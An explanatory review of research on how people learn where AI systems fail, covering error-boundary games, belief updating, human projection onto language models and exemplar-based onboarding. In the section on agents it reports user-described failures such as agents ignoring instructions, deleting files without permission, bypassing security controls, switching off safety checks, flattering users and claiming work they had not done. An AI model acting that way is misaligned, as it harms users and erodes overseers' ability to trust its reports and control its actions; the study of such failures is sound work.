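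The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because such failures are surprising. The result suggests that people don't avoid an AI just because it fails in unexpected places. In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. The average bid can't show whether people learned the pattern, because someone who had learned it should bid more on the diagrams that the tool draws well and less on the others, and these changes can cancel out.

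To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well an AI's failures match what users expect and how clearly users can see where the failures lie. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. In this experiment, both patterns of failure were about equally visible because both depended on the complexity of the diagram. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which the failures depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. They expect such failures to reduce use more than failures on easy tasks did.

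That experiment would test CAJA's question about stochasticity on the kind of AI that many people now use. The answer matters for language models because small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) states that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines the effect of noticeable errors on people's estimates of an automated aid's reliability, not whether people can tell where the aid fails. The case that simple, regular errors are easier to learn therefore still rests mainly on CAJA.

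### Choosing an AI for the pattern of its errors

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers of AI advisers prefer simple error boundaries, keep errors as regular as possible and use fewer features where they can. Between two models of similar accuracy, a developer should choose the one whose errors are less random. If that model is slightly less accurate, she should weigh the lost accuracy against the mistakes users would make because they couldn't predict the other model's errors.

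CAJA's payoffs show how large this trade can be. A player who knows the error boundary of an AI that is right 80% of the time earns 320 cents per 100 objects. If an AI's errors are completely unpredictable, her best option is to accept all its answers, and it would have to be right 96% of the time for her to earn as much. But if she learns only enough of the 80% AI's boundary to avoid half of its errors, she earns 160 cents, and an unpredictable AI would need only 88% accuracy to match that. If accepting a wrong answer lost 4 cents instead of 16, an unpredictable AI would need only 90% accuracy to match full knowledge of the 80% one. A developer can't choose well between a more predictable AI and a more accurate one without measuring how much users learn.

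Druce and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the StarCraft study, that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a complex and more capable one. This inference is reasonable given how much their participants gained by understanding the AI's failures, but the study didn't compare a simple AI with a more capable one.

Errors that follow a short rule can also fall mostly on one group of people. A doctor can easily learn that a model errs on elderly patients, but every elderly patient then depends on her remembering this and having time to check. Scattered errors are harder to catch but spread the risk across patients. When the group is defined by age, sex or race, a developer may have good reason to reject the more learnable pattern even if it produces better decisions on average.

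A model whose decisions are easy to describe can still make errors that are hard to describe. A classifier that predicts "no readmission" for everyone is as simple as possible, but its errors are exactly the patients who return to hospital, and describing them in advance is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. Researchers already have methods for training models with simple decision boundaries. Bansal and colleagues mention one that favors models a small decision tree can imitate, but they say developers still need algorithms that make error boundaries parsimonious and regular.

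In the meantime, they suggest giving users a scratchpad that records and summarizes the AI's errors, which might let people cope with a more complex boundary. They also cite Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), who used decision trees to predict where a model fails so that engineers could debug it. A developer choosing between two models could use the same technique before release, by fitting a small tree to each model's errors on test cases and checking how many of those errors it predicts. The tree would have to use only features that users can see, because they couldn't apply a rule based on anything else.

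## How users learn from experience where an AI fails

Few users see an analysis of where their AI fails, so they have to learn from the errors they happen to encounter. Bansal and colleagues illustrated this learning by plotting the choices of one CAJA player. The objects in her game had three visible features, and the AI, Marvin, erred on every small circle and nothing else.

Early on, she accepted Marvin's answer on a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She learned to override small red circles but kept accepting answers on small blue ones, and lost money several times before overriding those too. Then she accepted another answer on a small red circle and lost again. After that, she overrode every small circle, whatever its color, and made the best choice each time. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

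Her relapse suggests that until then she had been remembering two kinds of object instead of following one rule. But the researchers inferred her beliefs from her choices, and one wrong choice could also have been a slip.

Bansal and colleagues call a mental model over-fitted if it leaves out some of the cases where the AI errs, as hers did when it covered only small red circles. A mental model is over-generalized if it includes cases the AI gets right, as hers would have if she had overridden all small objects. A mental model can be both. For example, a player who sees Marvin fail on a small red circle and blames the color will override large red squares needlessly and still accept wrong answers on small blue circles.

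The researchers measured regret across all players, meaning the reward someone who knows the error boundary would earn minus the average player's reward in the same round. Regret fell over the rounds. Early in the game, it was highest in rounds where Marvin erred, partly because accepting a wrong answer reduces the reward more than overriding a right one. Although average regret falls gradually, an individual may improve in jumps, as this player did when she finally saw the connection between her mistakes.

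### What a user has to see

To learn from a case, a user needs to know both the AI's answer and the right answer. CAJA players can find out both within seconds, but some mistakes are easier to notice from their scores than others. When a player with an over-fitted belief accepts a wrong answer, her score drops. A player with an over-generalized belief presses the compute button when Marvin is right, and her score stays the same, as it would if Marvin were wrong. She can compare the computed label with Marvin's recommendation, but nothing prompts her to.

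Outside the game, users who override the AI often can't find out whether it was right. A loan officer who rejects an applicant the AI would have approved never learns whether that person would have repaid. If she wrongly believes the AI is unreliable on self-employed applicants, and so rejects them all, she will never see evidence that she is mistaken.

To escape, she would have to accept some answers that she expects to be wrong. Suppose that CAJA hid Marvin's answer whenever a player pressed compute, and that a player who overrides all small objects starts to wonder about small squares. If Marvin's errors follow a clean rule, accepting one answer on a small square settles the matter. Let q be the chance, in her view, that Marvin gets small squares right, and n the number of small squares still to come. Testing pays on average if

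4qn > 16(1 − q).

With one small square left, q must be above 80%, the usual threshold for accepting. With 20 left, it only has to be above about 17%, because a successful test lets the player accept all the others. So early in a long game, she should test even beliefs she is fairly sure of. But a loan officer has less freedom to experiment with bad loans, and if the AI's errors are irregular, a user learns little from one test.

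On some tasks, users never learn the right answer. In an experiment described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds, but they saw the correct answer each time. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in practice, and that some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer. Users might still notice other signs of error, such as a change in the model's style of argument.

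Lu and Yin studied reliance under limited feedback in 2021. They found that people fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on an AI either too much or too little. One obvious rule of thumb is to judge the AI by how often it agrees with you. Suppose that the questions have two possible answers, that the user is right on a share u of them and the AI on a share p, and that their errors are unrelated. They then agree on a share

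up + (1 − u)(1 − p).

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 95%-accurate AI on 86% of questions and with a 75%-accurate one on 70%, so she can probably tell them apart. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the figures are 59% and 55%. A user who is right 50% of the time will agree with every AI half the time. Agreement is therefore least informative for the people who most need help. Users also can't detect an AI's mistakes from agreement when they make the same mistakes themselves.

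An organization could collect evidence by asking users to correct the AI's mistakes, but this may change how accurate they think the AI is. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who gave a system corrective feedback thought it was significantly less accurate than people who gave none, regardless of how its accuracy had changed.

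### Advice without outcomes

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to an AI when they never learn whether it was right. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the process behind the AI's advice.) Their 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

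Participants left their first estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. If an estimate above 50% counts as answering "over 21", their first answers were right 61.8% of the time and their final answers 66.2%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most participants would have done better if they had always adopted its answer.

When the AI contradicted participants, those who had been more confident revised their estimates more. Participants who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI said "over". Those who had put it between 40% and 50% changed their estimates by about 8 points.

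Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the opposite pattern. The AI said "over" about 2.75 times as often for people who were over 21 as for people who were not. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's own, hearing "over" should raise an estimated 2.5% chance that someone is over 21 to only about 7%, and a 45% chance to 69%. Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule predicted participants' average behavior better, in which they keep their estimate if the AI agrees with them and otherwise move it a bit more than halfway toward 50%.

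When users can't check whether an AI's answers were right, their best clue to where it fails is a disagreement on a case they are sure about. These participants tended to doubt themselves rather than the AI. That may have been sensible, since the AI was more accurate than 98.4% of participants were in their first answers, but it means a confident user can miss a real error.

Kovach and colleagues also tested whether participants reacted to "obvious mistakes" by the AI. They counted rounds in which a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI said the opposite, and the participant moved her estimate by no more than five points. The AI seemed wrong to the participant in these rounds but may have been right. Participants revised their estimate in the next round 10.7% of the time after such an event and 22.0% of the time otherwise, but many of these events came from people who seldom revised anything.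 After the researchers controlled for the person, the round and the kind of case, the chance of revising was only 0.7 percentage points lower after such an event, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.184). The average movement toward the AI's advice was also 0.7 points lower, which is significant (p = 0.021).

Participants revised their estimates in much the same way in the second 80 rounds as in the first, and their final answers did not become significantly more accurate with practice. Telling half of them at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time didn't noticeably change how they used its advice. Afterwards, this group estimated that the AI had been right 68% of the time on average, and the group given no information estimated 67%.

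### How fast beliefs move when outcomes are visible

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave its 240 participants much better evidence. They did three tasks in random order, with ten trials in each. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when it judged grammar, 60% when it planned a day's travel, and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, so they learned as much about the AI when they answered themselves. They ended each trial by estimating how likely the AI was to be right on the next one.

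The researchers compared each change in this belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires:

(f − m)/(n + t).

Here f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the Bayesian belief before the trial, t is the number of trials seen so far, and n is the weight of the starting belief, measured in trials. The researchers estimated n by asking participants beforehand what they would believe after one right answer or one wrong one. Suppose a participant starts at 60% with n = 9. If the AI fails on the first trial, she should lower her belief by 0.6/10, or 6 percentage points. On average, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have (a ratio of 0.52).

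*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), by the same researchers, reanalyzed all 7,200 trials behind this average and found that 67.3% of reports did not change. Among those that did, the ratio of the change to the Bayesian step was 0.95, compared with 0.49 across all classifiable reports. People may therefore keep their beliefs unchanged most of the time and, when they do update, do so by roughly the right amount, rather than always updating by half as much as they should.

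That conclusion needs care, because selecting only the reports that moved is bound to make people look more responsive. Biswas and colleagues point out that participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter the change. But rounding alone probably doesn't explain why reports move slowly on average. Someone whose belief rises by 2 points per trial and who moves the slider only in steps of 10 will show four unchanged reports and then a jump of 10, but over many trials her reports will still move by an average of 2 points per trial.

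The errors in participants' final beliefs also suggest that they really were slow to change their minds. Participants who never changed their reports in any task were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. The others' average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points. If they had given their starting belief the weight of ten trials and followed Bayes' rule, they would have halved their error to about 15 points, and keeping a tally would have given them the AI's exact record.

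People were more likely to change their report when results differed more from their beliefs. These differences were just as large for participants who never changed their report, so they had as much reason to change it as everyone else. Neither AI literacy nor enjoyment of hard thinking predicted whose reports stayed the same during a task.

### Beliefs that carry over to another task

Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task into the next. In Biswas and colleagues' main analysis, participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 points higher. The estimate was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis, but the lower figure is probably closer to the real carry-over because the simpler analysis adjusts less for people who are optimistic about AI in every task. Each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust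 in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since participants knew they were working with the same AI, and someone new to a task has little else to go on. The carry-over still misled them because the AI's accuracy differed so much between tasks. A multipurpose assistant can mislead its users in the same way. Someone who watches it fail at grammar may trust it less with travel plans before seeing it plan a trip.

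These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. When the researchers considered belief and self-confidence together, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about a fifth, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh.

### First impressions

If an AI's accuracy stays the same, the order of its successes and failures shouldn't affect how someone judges its overall reliability. Five errors followed by five right answers are the same evidence as the reverse, but people often treat them differently. Biswas and colleagues cite classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn, who found that people sometimes give too much weight to early evidence and sometimes to late evidence. They also cite a more recent study by Schreiner and colleagues, in which people gave the most weight to the latest result.

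*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people with a positive first impression of an AI later predicted its performance more accurately. One possible reason is that people who lose faith early stop paying attention to where the AI does well.

When errors follow a rule, their order also matters, because the variety of errors a user sees early on can be as important as the number. The CAJA player lost money on a small red circle and focused on that exact kind of object. If her next loss had been on a small blue circle, she might have seen at once that color was irrelevant. She could not have learned from more losses on small red circles whether Marvin also erred on blue ones.

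### Inferring what people believe about an AI's abilities

Biswas and colleagues asked for one probability, which shows how reliable a person thinks an AI is overall. Kelly and colleagues studied whether people distinguish an AI's strengths from its weaknesses. In January 2023, they had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI and human partners with similar accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of participants saw both true scores after each set.

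The researchers analyzed the estimates with item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the number of questions that person i answers correctly in set j is

x = f(aᵢ − dⱼ),

where a is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the set, and f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. Neither a nor d is visible, but with many people and many sets one can work out which values best explain the scores.

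Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the scores that participants estimated. If a participant estimates that the AI got x° questions right, then x° = f(a° − d°), where a° is the ability she attributes to the AI and d° is how hard she thinks the questions are for it. The researchers can therefore infer a° without asking her to state it. Participants with an accurate AI partner attributed to it an ability on questions about cities 1.72 units above their own, which corresponds to a 27-point higher chance of a right answer. For equally accurate human partners, the difference was 0.79 units, or 16 points.

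The researchers tested whether people distinguish between topics by comparing two versions of the model. In one, each participant attributes a single ability to the AI; the other allows four, one for each topic. They used both versions to predict estimates that they had held back. On average (a geometric mean), the four-ability version assigned a probability of about 18% to the participant's actual estimate, compared with about 16% for the single-ability version and about 8% for random guessing. People therefore form some idea of where an AI is strong or weak, although allowing a separate ability for each topic improves the predictions only modestly.

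Participants expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others. They expected this much less of a human partner, although the real abilities of both varied in similar ways. The first round of feedback led participants paired with a weaker AI to lower their estimates for all four topics, including math and video games, where their estimates were already too low. By the fourth round they had begun to separate the topics, but their estimates were still too close together. This is the kind of over-generalized belief that CAJA players can form, except that it covers whole subjects.

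Participants' estimates of the AI's overall performance changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions per set higher than an equally accurate person. Kelly and colleagues tested only trivia and online workers, so an expert who uses the same AI every day may learn more.

### How fast and how finely people can learn an error boundary

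The CAJA player took about 45 rounds to learn a rule with two conditions, even though she had only three features to watch, the errors followed the rule without exception, and feedback was immediate. If Marvin erred on a fifth of the objects, she had seen about nine errors by then. Right answers help a user discard rules that are too broad, but only errors show her that the AI has a weak spot. The weak spots of a more accurate AI therefore take longer to learn. If nine errors are enough, a user will see them in 180 cases when the AI is right 95% of the time, and in 900 when it is right 99% of the time. If she learns the outcome of only one case in ten, she will need ten times as many cases.

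The number of errors a user sees also limits how detailed her beliefs about the AI can be. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of one group of patients and 70% of another, and a doctor has seen ten patients from each. Even if she remembers every case and learns every outcome, there is about a one-in-five chance that the AI has made no more errors in the worse group than in the better one.

The imaginary doctor's old classifier made 50 errors on 1,000 patients, all of them on younger ones. That is plenty to learn a rule about age. It would also be enough to compare eight groups defined by three yes-or-no features, since each group would average about six errors. But six such features define 64 groups, which would average less than one error each. Unless the errors follow a rule that involves only one or two of those features, she will not learn which groups to worry about, even after a year of careful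 attention. Someone who had tested the classifier on many more patients could tell her.

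## What people expect of language models, and where those expectations fail

The imaginary doctor's classifier answers one question about one kind of case. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts any request a person can type. A manager may ask it to summarize a meeting, check a contract and plan a trip. Many of her requests are new, so she has no record of how the model does on them. Nobody could test it on every request in advance, so she has to guess from the few answers she has seen. She also doesn't know which features of a request make the model fail. An object in CAJA has a short list of visible features, but a language model might fail because of a request's topic, length or one unusual word.

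### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. It can be written as

b(x | x′, h),

the probability that a person gives to model h answering question x correctly, after she has seen its answer to another question x′.

To measure it, the researchers asked online workers how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from two standard collections of test questions and covered 79 tasks, from law to working out players' positions in a soccer match.

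For most pairs of questions picked at random, people's estimates didn't change. Most people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a TV sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the next pairs. After repeating this over several stages, they had 18,972 responses.

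They then used BERT to model the function. Given two questions and whether the language model had answered one of them correctly, BERT predicted whether a person would revise her estimate for the other. In tests on new pairs, it ranked a pair that changed people's minds above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule that used only whether the answer was right. How people generalize is therefore fairly predictable from the questions. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

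### When a more capable model does worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which such guesses make a better model less useful. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user works out that A is only good for arithmetic, so she asks it nothing else. She sees B solve a hard calculus problem and trusts it with all her mathematics. If she has 100 questions of each of the three kinds, she gets 100 right answers from A, and 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones from B. At CAJA's payoffs, she earns 400 cents with A and loses 800 with B.

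The researchers prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model can answer everything another can and neither is always right or always wrong. To test whether it happens in practice, they compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight real models. Their score is higher when belief is high in right answers and low in wrong ones, and they can give wrong answers more weight to represent higher stakes. For a user who relies on a model when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). For a user who requires 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

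One likely reason is that people see a capable model succeed more often. That makes them more confident in its answers to all related questions, including those it will get wrong.

The reversal is less alarming than it sounds, however. The scores at 99% are close together and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score also measures how well people foresee a typical error, so it does not depend on how many errors there are. At 99% it is almost exactly the average doubt people have about answers that turn out wrong, which means they gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. If a strong model made 200 errors per 1,000 questions and a weak one made 600, and people accepted wrong answers at those rates, they would accept about 124 wrong answers from the strong model and 365 from the weak one. GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to foresee,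 but the result does not show that GPT-4 did more damage overall.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people may generalize by assuming that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They call this human projection. Their model, like the equation Kelly and colleagues used, combines the AI's ability with each task's difficulty. In the model, people judge that difficulty at least partly by how hard the task is for humans.

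A made-up example shows how this can affect trust. Suppose that a user thinks an AI is either weak, with an ability of 1, or strong, with an ability of 4, and that the odds of a right answer are the AI's ability divided by the task's difficulty. An easy task has a difficulty of 0.5 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2.

| What the user sees | Chance if the AI is weak | Chance if it is strong | Effect on the odds that it is strong |
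|---|---|---|---|
| Right on an easy task | 67% | 89% | multiplied by 1.33 |
| Wrong on an easy task | 33% | 11% | divided by 3 |
| Right on a hard task | 33% | 67% | multiplied by 2 |
| Wrong on a hard task | 67% | 33% | divided by 2 |

Users lower their opinion of an AI more when it fails an easy task than when it fails a hard one, and raise it more when it succeeds at a hard task than at an easy one. This is a sensible way to judge a student, but it misleads users when the tasks that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people.

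Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. The 911 participants predicted that it would get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated its accuracy on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

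The researchers then revealed one of ChatGPT's answers and asked participants to revise an earlier prediction. The revisions went as the model predicts. Impressive successes also distorted people's beliefs more than silly mistakes did. The researchers' estimates imply that a success on a very hard problem raised the prediction by about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one, while a failure on a very easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

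Projection can also lead people to use an AI too much. In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether a person or the AI should do a task, and saw the result each time. People succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. The best plan was therefore to give people the easy tasks and the AI the hard ones. But someone who ranks people and the AI by a single ability sees the AI do better on hard tasks and concludes that it must be better at easy ones too. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every task, and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", only 15% gave it every task, and 73% chose the best plan.

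In a field experiment, researchers showed about 900 current and expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some of these mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more strangely, advice on baby food. Participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and most of its answers were very useful. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second (roughly six and 15 people) went on to use it, so the effect on real use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

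People also expect an AI to make humanlike choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Do strange failures put people off?

Findings by Anthis and colleagues seem to contradict the projection account, since people bid about as much after failures on simple diagrams as after failures on complex ones. The researchers had expected the gap between the two bids to widen when people saw several failures, but it didn't (p = 0.733).

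They also predicted that failures on simple diagrams would be at least as bad as two additional failures on complex ones. They counted this as confirmed if people who saw failures on simple diagrams bid less than 5 cents more than people who saw two more failures on complex ones. The prediction was confirmed for three failures against five (p = 0.016) but not for one against three (p = 0.050). The confirmation means little, because going from three failures to five lowered bids by only 2 cents on average, so the prediction could have been confirmed even if difficulty made no difference.

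Bids were also an insensitive measure. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often on new diagrams as on the ten they had seen, a chance at the 50-cent reward should have been worth 20 cents less to them after five failures than after one. Their average bid fell by only 6 cents. In a questionnaire, however, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them did fall slightly more after failures on simple diagrams (by 0.09 points, one-sided p = 0.036).

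The projection account doesn't clearly predict a difference in bids. All participants saw the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, so those who saw it fail on simple ones also saw it succeed on complex ones. In the made-up example, failing an easy task and passing a hard one multiplies the odds that the AI is strong by 2/3, and so does failing the hard task and passing the easy one. In that simple model, whatever the abilities and difficulties, only the number of successes matters when everyone sees the same tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux revealed a single answer, so participants saw no success that could offset a silly mistake. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a strange failure does the most harm when it is one of the first things a user sees.

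### Do language models still fail on easy tasks?

Projection does harm mainly when the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that tasks that were easy for people also tended to be easy for the models. But even the larger models, with more training to follow instructions, had no range of easy tasks that users could safely leave unchecked. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher commenting on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that such models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding a question. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models of late 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, so the collection shows that the problem persisted but not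 how common it was.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still show a mismatch between what people find hard and what models get wrong on some tasks. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, more than 80% of people found words such as "loll" and "illicit", which the models missed about 98% of the time. Puzzle difficulty also matched more closely between models than between any model and people. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, most models did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

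A teacher who has an AI grade the questions that seem straightforward may not be choosing the ones it will score well. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines results from many studies of AI scoring short answers, finds that agreement among human graders on a question doesn't predict how well an AI will score it.

People and models overlap more in what they find hard on other tasks. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested "garden path" sentences, whose opening words lead the reader to misunderstand them. Larger models resembled people more than smaller ones did in which sentences they found hard. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found a similar trend across seven kinds of sentence. None of these works repeats Zhou and colleagues' comparison on the newest models, so it is unclear whether the mismatch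 has shrunk overall. Human difficulty is therefore a useful clue to model errors only on some tasks, and a user may not know which ones.

### Reading confidence from the wording

Chatbots seldom show a confidence score, so users might instead look for signs of doubt in the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's estimates of whether an answer was right with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence therefore contains some information about likely errors that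 its usual explanations leave out.

Users can't reliably learn where a model will fail by asking it which tasks are hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had language models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings were otherwise poor predictors of where they would succeed. Adding a red herring to a task lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on tasks the models had rated easy.

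### What people expect of agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps and can edit files or send emails. People also have expectations about how an agent will do the work. It can produce a working program but delete a file that it had no permission to touch. The error boundary does not cover this kind of failure, because the program is right.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described violated expectations. They sorted the failures into 23 categories. Most often, agents kept running without making progress (15.4% of the reported failures), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%), or claimed to have done things they hadn't (10.3%).

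People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these shares don't show how often each failure happens. The researchers therefore asked 73 experienced users to judge five categories each, with a written scenario for each category. Thirteen of the 17 users who judged overconfidence had encountered it, and 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to the user despite the evidence. Only five of 17 had encountered an agent bypassing a security control, and one of 14 had encountered one exposing private information.

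People tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Users form their beliefs from the failures they see, so a user may learn that her agent flatters her but never find out that it switched off a safety check. The low figures for hidden failures may be underestimates for the same reason.

Users also forget many of the failures they see. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example, without prompting, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later judged that category had experienced it.

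People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with it. One participant now reviews every code change instead of trusting the agent's summary. But the people who notice a failure may also be those who met a mild version, and people badly hurt by one may have stopped using agents and so never joined the study.

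### Too irregular to learn, or too rare to matter?

One pessimistic view is that language models fail too irregularly for anyone to learn where. Their sensitivity to small changes in wording gives this view some support. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed on ten closely related versions of a request. For one type of instruction, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88%, and that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%. A user who sees Qwen3-32B succeed once has little idea whether it will succeed when she rephrases the request, much as CAJA players couldn't cope with errors that might occur anywhere. A single success from GPT-5 would mislead her much less often.

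Errors can also follow patterns that are easy to describe. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were mostly on questions that required probability calculations or concerned science that is still changing, and different models often gave the same wrong answers. A genetics student could easily remember this pattern but would be less likely to discover it alone, because people expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at others, as Kelly and colleagues found. The pessimistic view therefore seems too strong as a claim about all errors, but it is more convincing as a claim about what users can work out without help.

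If the stakes stay the same, knowing where a model errs becomes less valuable as models improve. At CAJA's payoffs, the value of knowing the error boundary falls from 80 cents per 100 answers at 95% accuracy to 16 cents at 99%. But people may respond to better models by giving them more important work. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the share of failures that involved ignored instructions or poor planning fell from 31% to 21% in about 18 months, while the share that involved wasted time and resources rose. They offer one possible interpretation, that people began to delegate larger tasks as models got better at following instructions. An error in a larger task can do more harm, which can cancel the benefit of fewer errors.

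Rarer errors also take longer to learn from, and a user who has seen none can't be sure that there are none. Suppose every answer she has checked on one kind of task was right. A model that is right only 80% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving 14 right answers in a row. So at CAJA's stakes, where accepting the model's answers is worthwhile if it is right more than 80% of the time, 14 right answers are fairly good evidence that she can rely on it. If an error is so serious that she needs 99% reliability, she has to check 299 answers without finding a mistake for equally strong evidence. To do this for 20 unrelated kinds of task, she would have to check about 6,000 answers.

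## Teaching users with selected examples

A developer who has already tested an AI on thousands of cases can spare users most of that checking by showing them a few of the results. The hope is that someone who studies ten well-chosen cases can predict where the AI will fail on the rest. Researchers call these cases exemplars and this training onboarding. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) mentions an early attempt from 2018, in which researchers hand-picked seven examples to teach crowdworkers about an AI that answered questions about pictures. The workers became better at detecting its failures. Mozannar and colleagues wanted an algorithm to choose the examples, so they needed a theory of what a person learns from each one.

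### The assumed learner

Their theory assumes a user whose own skill at the task stays the same during training, as one might expect of an expert. She starts with some habit about when to rely on the AI. From each example zᵢ, she remembers which choice would have been best, accepting the AI's answer or using her own. She also remembers a limit γᵢ on how far the lesson extends. When a new case z arrives, she applies the lesson if

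K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ,

where K measures how similar the two cases seem to her. If several lessons apply and disagree, she follows the majority, giving more weight to closer examples. If none applies, she falls back on her old habit.

The best choice depends on both the user's accuracy and the AI's, so two users of the same AI may need opposite lessons from the same example.

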